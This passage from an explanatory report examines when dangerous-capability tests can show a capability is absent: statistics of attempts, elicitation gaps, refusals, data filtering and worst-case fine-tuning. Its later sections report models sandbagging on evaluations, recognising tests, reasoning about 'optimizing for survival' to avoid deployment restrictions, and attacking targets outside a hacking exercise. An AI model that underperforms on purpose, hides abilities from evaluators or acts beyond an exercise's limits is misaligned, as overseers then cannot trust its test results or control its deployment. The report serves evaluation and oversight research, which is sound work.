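*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, develops these ideas into a set of tests for developers. A developer first names the success rate that would be unacceptable, then works out how many attempts it needs to show that the model's rate is lower. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had reported that a capability was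 absent after too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them. The models may still have lacked those capabilities.

A test can also be too small to clear a model that is safe enough. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 0.1% and Fenwick wants to show that it is below 1%. If Fenwick plans 299 attempts and needs Heron to fail all of them, there is a 26% chance that Heron will succeed at least once. With 473 planned attempts, Fenwick could have tolerated one success. It can't fairly extend the test after seeing a success, because a company that keeps extending its test until the result looks good will reach the wrong answer too often. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential test, which reviews the evidence as the attempts come in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average.

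Testing for many hazards raises the requirement again. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for this. The simplest divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so with ten capabilities Fenwick would need 528 straight failures on each to show a success rate below 1%.

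All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. If Fenwick's 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six tasks, and Heron did the same thing on every try at a given task, Fenwick would have only six independent results, and the upper bound would be 39%.

The tasks must also be a fair sample of what attackers would try, which is hard to ensure because nobody has a list of future cyberattacks. The choice of tasks can change the result. When METR (2026) updated the set behind its time horizons in January, its estimate of how long horizons had taken to double since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks seemed to differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. If Fenwick's tasks are harder or stranger than an attacker's would be, 299 failures could give a precise estimate of the model's success rate on those tasks but a poor estimate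 of its success rate in real attacks.

More attempts don't correct poor elicitation. If the testers used a bad prompt 299 times, they have shown only that the model rarely succeeds with that prompt.

### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that the first three premises usually go unstated. A system card may report that the model failed and leave readers to assume that the testers considered the right dangers, chose the right tasks and drew out the model's full ability. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify each of these assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications.

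A developer has to make further assumptions when it uses test results from one model to make a claim about a future model. Fenwick might test Heron, find no warning signs, and conclude that a somewhat larger successor will also be safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumes that warning signs appear before the danger does, and that they appear early enough for one of Fenwick's periodic tests to catch them first. They think that nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. Claims that a new model has barely changed since the last full assessment share part of this problem.

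Barnett and Thiergart go further in the second paper, arguing that no test of behavior can establish the most a model can do. A success proves only that the model can do at least that much. They cite a case in which new software around an unchanged model raised its single-attempt success rate at exploiting one type of flaw from 5% to 71%. The statistical upper bound in Fenwick's test does not contradict them, because it applies only to Heron's success rate under the conditions Fenwick tested.

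Taken literally, Barnett and Thiergart's position would make it impossible to clear any model by testing it, which seems too strong. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019 that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe however cleverly anyone uses it. The disagreement is about models that are closer to being dangerous, and it also depends on the type of danger. For misuse, testers only have to match human attackers. Barnett and Thiergart have a much stronger case when a model acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out.

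They argue that development should stop if a developer cannot justify its assumptions, and they believe many of these assumptions can't be justified at present. A reader could reject that rule, which depends on how sure a developer must be before going ahead, and still want the list of assumptions.

METR tried something similar on a small scale in 2025, when it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" as part of its review of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that companies present a "Validity Case" linking their measurements to the claims they make from them, and warns that filling in documents cannot establish that link. On a checklist, for example, Fenwick could tick a box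 marked "representative tasks" without giving any evidence that its tasks were representative.

### When scores approach the threshold

The inability argument gets weaker as models improve, even before they cross a threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* recommends the argument for systems with low enough capabilities and says that confidence in it should fall as scores near the threshold. If a model is far below the threshold, the conclusion can hold even when the tests are somewhat unrepresentative and the threshold is somewhat misplaced, but if the model is close, either error could mean it is already dangerous. Sandbagging also becomes a more serious possibility as models become more capable.

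Some models are now so capable that it is hard to measure how far below a threshold they are. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026), who works at METR, discussed METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's time horizon on software tasks was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the benchmark was nearly saturated. The model could do most of the tasks, and the few hard ones left gave little information. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, the best estimate would have put this model well below the threshold, but the confidence interval would have included values above it.

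METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." With longer tasks, there is more that strong models can fail at. But Cotra had pointed out that METR had more often guessed how long people would take on the long tasks in its earlier set, instead of timing them.

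In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer arguing that its model lacks a capability therefore has to rely on that model's own horizon, which is less certain than the trend.

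Models still fail at some work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A developer might cite a result like this as evidence that its model cannot yet do AI research by itself. But experts have to read and score each design, so testing hundreds of them is expensive. If a model produced only twenty designs and all were useless, its true success rate could plausibly still be as high as 14%.

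High scores can also mislead, by overstating what a model can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most real jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data suggested and 41 times as long as Google's. Likewise, a model that passes a clean hacking test may do badly against a real network defended by people. A model that starts passing its proxy tests therefore enters what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity."

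At that point, the AI Security Institute expects developers to argue from safeguards instead. The developer still has to test for inability, but now it must show that attackers cannot get past the safeguards. In a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, testers look for ways to get around the protections and try to carry them out. Fenwick would again have to ask whether its testers were as resourceful as real attackers, and how many failed attempts would be enough.

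## Why tests can understate what a model can do

Suppose Fenwick's testers give Heron 300 laboratory questions, and it answers 10% correctly. A user with better instructions, a search engine and a week to work might get 40% from the same model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test elicits and the ability a capable user could elicit.

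A gap like this can undermine an inability argument even if every score is accurate. If Heron becomes dangerous at 30%, Fenwick has drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement of 10%. However, testers only have to learn which side of the threshold a model is on, not the most it can do. OpenAI says it designs its elicitation to detect whether a model has reached its thresholds.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's capability applies only to one testing setup unless it also covers how the testers elicited the capability. The audit cites METR's work on certain agent tasks, where changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version. Tests can understate what a model can do for several reasons, each with its own remedy.

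### Refusals that look like inability

A model scores zero on a question it refuses to answer, and a reader may mistake that zero for ignorance. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about making biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, describes a version trained before the release that almost never refused and had extra training in biology. That version scored higher than the experts. Some of the gain was new ability, but the original zero did not measure what the model knew.

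When refusals hide what a model can do, the remedy is to test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, or at least to get around the refusals. This matters more for some hazards than others. On the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused and OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version of o3 for comparison. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

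For each test, a system card should give the refusal rate and the model version tested. If Fenwick reports a biology score of 2% but no refusal rate, outsiders can't tell whether Heron lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

### Poor prompts and missing tools

The wording of a question can change the quality of the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Standard ways to get better answers include showing the model a few solved examples and asking it to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Testers can also give the model tools and build better software around it, which led to the jump in hacking success that Barnett and Thiergart cite.

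Testers sometimes leave out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting." (Best-of-N means generating several answers and keeping the best.) The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. It had recorded the gaps in an internal report, but the public review did not name the tests or estimate how much higher the scores might have been.

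The same review shows how a deadline can make tests understate a model's abilities even more. Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days late because its staff wanted more time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That is a reasonable trade for better tests, although it leaves a model in use for longer between them.

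More tools do not always help. Web browsing raised gpt-oss's biology scores, but in cybersecurity the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Testers therefore have to try the tools that suit the hazard and see which ones help.

The report should list the tools, surrounding software and prompting methods used, and relate them to the resources an attacker could have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' policies on this point. One company got 75% for tying its elicitation effort to attackers' resources and naming some of its techniques. It lost marks because it did not say what resources it assumed attackers had, or how much computing power it would use for further training.

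### Too few attempts, too little computing time

A test can also understate what a model can do by allowing too little time or money. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of realistic cybersecurity tasks, varied how much of each an agent could spend per task. Raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes increased success rates substantially, and extending it to 90 minutes brought a smaller gain. Raising the budget from $1 to $5 per task also brought meaningful gains. Claude Opus 4.5, which costs more per word processed, did poorly on small budgets but could achieve the best results on a large one. A developer that tested it only at $1 per task would have ranked it below models that it can beat with a larger budget.

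Extra spending improves results on some tasks more than on others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, rose with the budget, though unevenly across tasks. On a test of defensive security work, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. A flat result like this suggests that an attacker with more money and the same setup would do no better.

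*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves that when an agent makes many separate attempts and keeps the best, its Elo rating rises by the same number of points each time the computing power used doubles. Elo is the rating system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

A simple case shows why. Suppose one contestant submits the best of k attempts and an equally able rival submits a single attempt. Any of the k + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best one, so the first contestant wins with probability k/(k + 1), which is odds of k to 1. In Elo points the lead is:

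400 × log₁₀(k)

Ten attempts are worth 400 points, 100 are worth 800, and 1,000 are worth 1,200. Performance keeps rising, but each further gain of 400 points takes ten times as many attempts as the last.

Agents that work through one long session can at first improve faster than separate attempts would, because they learn from their mistakes. But *When Agents Slow Down* finds that past a certain point they do no better than separate attempts, and often do worse, because they manage their growing record of the work badly. With a large budget, it is therefore better to run more sessions in parallel. If Fenwick gives Heron a single ten-hour session and the score levels off after two hours, the plateau may be due to the limits of long sessions, and Heron may be capable of a higher score.

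Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognize a success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker could manage that while privately searching published code for flaws, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. In biology, the model has no hidden string of characters to confirm a correct answer, as it does in a hacking challenge. The researchers had it answer multiple-choice biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but its scores did not improve.

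For each test, a report needs to give the number of attempts, the time and money allowed for each, and how the testers combined the results. It should also show whether scores were still rising when the test stopped. Even many failures on a budget of $1 are weak evidence that the model would fail on a budget of $100.

### Abilities that prompting does not reveal

Sometimes a model has an ability that none of the testers' prompts bring out. Testers can then train the model further on the task and see whether the ability appears. To find out how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues made models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to do well at a task when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password, as an auditor would have to, and compared the result with the model's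 score with the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on one good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

The method depended on good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model recovered only part of its ability, no matter how many it was trained on. To prepare Claude 3 for its weapons and cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic had trained it on examples from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

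If there are no good worked examples, testers can mark the model's own answers right or wrong and reward the right ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never produced a correct solution, which left little to reward. The dangerous cases may be more like the mathematics. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write the worked examples, and the answers may be hard to mark too.

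It is uncertain how far these encouraging results apply to other models. In a small-scale comparison, models trained from the start to hide the ability took two to four times as much data to unlock as models trained to hide it afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own, which the next section discusses. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when a test model is trivial to unlock, success on it is more a sign of a weak lock than of a good method.

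Even so, further training recovers enough performance in these experiments that a developer whose model is near a threshold should have a reason for skipping it. A developer that does the training should disclose how much it did, where the examples came from and how good they were. If the examples were poor, scores that did not rise are weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Improvements found after the test

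Even a test done correctly can end up understating what a model can do, because someone may later invent a technique that improves the model's performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much such techniques, which they called post-training enhancements, add. They needed a common unit because a gain of five points on one benchmark may mean much more than five points on another.

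The compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of an enhancement as a multiple of the computing power used in training. Suppose a model was trained with computing power C, and training a model to match its enhanced performance without the enhancement would have taken computing power C′. The gain is C′/C. For example, if an enhanced Heron performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with five times the computing power, the gain is 5.

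Some of their estimates, all taken from other researchers' published results, were:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a search engine, calculator and other tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Showing it a few solved examples | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
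| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Running it as an agent that divides up work and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on one programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The low one-time costs matter most for an exclusion claim. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organizations could afford. One percent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so many more people could afford to improve such a model than to build one.

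These figures are old, and developers now build several of the techniques into their models, so the same techniques are unlikely to produce the same gains again. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and did not know how much the enhancements would add in combination. An enhancement that raises a model's score on one benchmark also doesn't make it better at everything, as extra training tends to. Even so, most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. For comparison, under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute was reason enough for a new assessment.

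Nobody can test a technique that doesn't exist yet, so the remedy is to leave a margin for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protections begin below the level of capability considered hazardous. METR (2024) made a similar proposal, supported by preliminary experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its margin would cover later improvements by the developer and by malicious outsiders, particularly if the outsiders steal the weights.

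It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling, but the company reported in its 2024 review that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it lacked the techniques to make confident ones. A developer in this position can still publish the margin it chose, the improvements that margin was meant to cover and the date by which it will test again.

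*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish every capability result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. Developers would keep monitoring the model wherever they still could, and outside groups would get the resources to try elicitation methods that the developer had not tried. Under this rule, Fenwick would report that Heron can do at least what the tests showed, and would need a separate argument, with a margin, to claim that Heron can do no more.

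### When the developer left the data out

A developer may also argue that a model lacks a capability because it was never trained on the relevant material. In data filtering, developers remove documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. This seems like it should close the elicitation gap entirely, since testers can't fail to draw out knowledge the model doesn't have.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for this idea. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on one form of a biology test, while their general abilities seemed unharmed.

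The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models on related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words), whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Filtering may also work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and found that the effect grew with model size. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power.

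But the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* stopped protecting against misuse once the model was given the missing information. The filtered models did well on a 1,000-question test in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful topics, helped on this test. No combination of defenses withstood both further training and supplied passages at once. So if Fenwick filters Heron Mini's training data and later gives it a search engine, the filtering no longer shows that the product can't answer questions about the filtered topics. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably add that when the answer is easy to look up, the user could have found it without the model.

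The resistance is also weaker than the figure of 10,000 steps suggests. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the filtering at less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text. Most of the protection may come from the difficulty of getting that text. The harmless proxy material and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

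### Evo 2 and other biology models

Scarcity of data gives less protection for models trained on genetic sequences, because many sequences are public. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) from its training data. Two studies in 2025 tested whether further training could undo the effect of this exclusion.

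Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that added training on some viruses helped a model with other viruses mainly when the two groups were closely related. After less than one hour of training on close relatives, using a single high-end chip, the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 could model a virus species absent from that training about as well as it modeled harmless sequences. With more distant relatives, much longer training improved the model by about 20% in one case and not significantly in another.

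Further training also raised the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results for human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect. This is a large relative gain, but the correlation is still low. Wei and colleagues also found that the model already contained some of the relevant information, which they could read out without retraining it. Leaving out the data had lowered the model's scores without fully removing the ability they were meant to measure.

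In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also retrained Evo 2 and recovered part of the lost capability. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no one had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was impossible to tell how much of the loss the retraining had reversed.

Maiwald and colleagues filled that gap for protein models. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins, more so in the larger models, but barely changed it on other proteins. Further training then brought the filtered models level with the unfiltered ones on two of the three tests, language modeling and predicting the effects of mutations. This cost more for larger models, but no more than about $80 even for the largest. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk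 Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

Filtering still has some value despite these results, and it may help a good deal with a closed model, whose users can't retrain it freely. But developers who say they left the data out still have to test what effect that had. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it had worked. An exclusion claim based on filtering needs all of these details, along with results from tests in which the model had access to the missing information. If outsiders will be able to retrain the model, the claim also needs test results from after retraining.

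### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. To check whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut the data in this way. The two did about equally well in biology, so OpenAI would have been wrong to rely on the reduction as evidence that the capability was missing.

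OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. This method, called worst-case fine-tuning, addresses several sources of the elicitation gap at once, because the resulting models did not refuse, had tools and had been trained for the task.

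The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. The cybersecurity version barely improved. Every model scored zero on the hardest exercises, which simulate a whole network, unless it had hints. The researchers also tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

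OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after this training.

This is much better evidence than an ordinary test, but it has weak points. In biology, the conclusion depends on the earlier judgment about o3, and there was little room for error because OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that the software around the model was simple, and that putting back the filtered documents might have raised the scores further. In cybersecurity, the margin was wider because OpenAI put o3 well below High.

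The study also excludes a third hazard that OpenAI's framework tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not train a worst-case version of gpt-oss for it because they reasoned that the model was not close to the threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that. They may well have been right, but they did not test this by experiment.

### Why open weights need a stronger case

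A company that keeps its model on its own servers can tolerate a modest elicitation gap, because its claim that a capability is absent has to hold only until the next test. The company can watch for misuse, test again when someone discovers a better technique, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if the new test finds the capability.

Once the weights are public, a claim that a hazard does not apply has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The developer can't see what users get the model to do, and it can't reverse the release if later discoveries undermine the claim. Attackers can remove the model's refusals, attach any tools they like and retrain it on whatever data they can find. OpenAI accepts in its model card that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks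 developers to do this testing before release if they will have no control afterwards.

If Fenwick wanted to publish Heron's weights, a low score for the finished product would be almost irrelevant. Fenwick would need to test a version that someone had deliberately tried to make dangerous. That version would also have to score further below the threshold than a hosted model would, because Fenwick would have no second chance to test.

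Comparing a model with other open models doesn't remove the risk that tests understate what it can do. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, since some other open model scored about as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of such releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could take open models past a dangerous threshold even if no single developer makes a large advance.

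## When a model or its developer underperforms on purpose

Testers can miss a model's ability because they used poor prompts or ran out of time. They can also miss it because the model or its developer is trying to get a low score, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) credits van der Weij and colleagues with first formalizing sandbagging for AI, as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The underperformance is strategic if the model or its developer caused it on purpose. The model must also perform meaningfully below its actual ability.

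### Four explanations for one low score

Suppose Fenwick gives Heron 100 biology questions with four answer choices each, and Heron gets 40 right. Heron's written reasoning sometimes includes statements that the questions look like a safety test. At least four explanations fit this result.

| Explanation | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Fenwick's prompts or tools were poor | Better prompts or tools raise the score, whether or not the questions look like a safety test |
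| Refusal | Heron declined to answer many questions | The refusal count is high, and a version that does not refuse scores better |
| Evaluation awareness alone | Heron recognized the test and did its best anyway | The score stays the same when the questions no longer look like a test |
| Sandbagging by the model | Heron knew more answers than it gave | The score drops when the same questions carry a label saying they test for danger |

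One way to check whether a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is to change how the test is described and see whether the score changes. This is more informative than training the model further on correct answers, which can raise the score of a badly prompted model as well as a sandbagging one. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answer harmless questions twice, the second time with a note presenting the questions as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation. The researchers count only questions that the same model answered correctly without the note, and they leave out attempts that gave no answer. This largely rules out ignorance and refusal as explanations for wrong answers given with the note.

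A model that is unsure of an answer may, by chance, get it right once and wrong the next time, so Fenwick should also repeat the test without the note. If Heron misses 5% of the questions on that repeat and 25% with the note, the note probably caused most of the difference.

A very low score can be suspicious. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. To do much worse than chance, a person or a model has to know many of the answers and avoid them.

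When told to underperform, the small models in that study instead favored certain answer positions. A model that always picks the third option scores about 25% regardless of its ability. Testers can look for this by shuffling the options, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one.

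### Underperforming without instructions

In the first experiments on sandbagging, researchers told models to fail. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", points out that van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. Their results show that models can sandbag when told to, but not that they would do so without being told.

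Later experiments dropped the instruction to underperform but kept an incentive. In one that Tice and colleagues describe, the model finds a note saying that it will not be deployed if it does too well on a mathematics test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 all underperformed. A model can sandbag in this way without any hostile aim. Sonnet did so in pursuit of being helpful, a goal it had acquired in training. The reason was presumably that it could help nobody unless Anthropic deployed it.

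Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has found similar behavior in OpenAI's models. According to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose so that it would keep its capabilities and could better achieve a long-term goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's tests, a near-final version of the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even in some cases where the prompt gave it no explicit goal. Apollo found cases where the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. It described the model's overall rate of covert deception as low but not zero. OpenAI did not publish how often the model sandbagged or how far its scores fell, so readers can't tell whether the effect was large enough to matter.

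Apollo's finding about biology and chemistry questions probably made no difference to the biology safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology. The finding matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out High capability based on two tests. The model did about as well as its predecessor on one and slightly worse on the other. Apollo's finding is a reason to check whether the model sandbagged on those two tests, though it is not evidence that it did. OpenAI does not mention such a check in its account of the tests.

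OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the test shows that it can underperform on purpose, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

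In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. This is encouraging only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught sandbagging if it had occurred. Anthropic's monitoring may be better at this than OpenAI's, but a reader would need to know how often it catches a model that has been set up to sandbag.

### Recognizing a test

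A model usually has to recognize a test before it can sandbag on its own initiative, and recent models often recognize tests. Apollo found that at high reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that, given these rates, the low levels of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

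How often a model's reasoning shows awareness of being evaluated depends heavily on how artificial the test is. OpenAI also had Astra continue more than 54,000 real coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original conversations, which involved several models, the rate was 0.76%.

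All of these figures count only awareness that a model puts into words. Transformer, an AI news publication, noted that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate may be higher. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, which suggested that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behavior.

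OpenAI tried to check for such effects in the coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer across those where neither model voiced any awareness. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better results, although the check could not account for awareness that the models did not voice.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 attempts, the model attacked simulated targets outside the exercise when it had not been told whether the internet was off limits. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were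 fake, the test overstated the danger.

Developers sometimes discard a test when the model recognizes it as one. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had clearly recognized them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Withholding the results is more honest than publishing a reassuring score, but it leaves the hazard unmeasured.

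### Developers who want a low score

A developer could instruct a model to do badly on a test. It could also make the model hide an ability unless given a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did in their experiments. Or it could test the model with little computing time, or run the test under several conditions and publish only the lowest score. Tice and colleagues expect that the incentive to understate a model's abilities will grow as models become more capable.

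Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had installed software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

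There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer deliberately making a model fail a dangerous-capability test to avoid having to apply safeguards. Anthropic's early tests lacked some basic elicitation techniques, but the company disclosed this itself, and nothing suggests that it wanted low scores.

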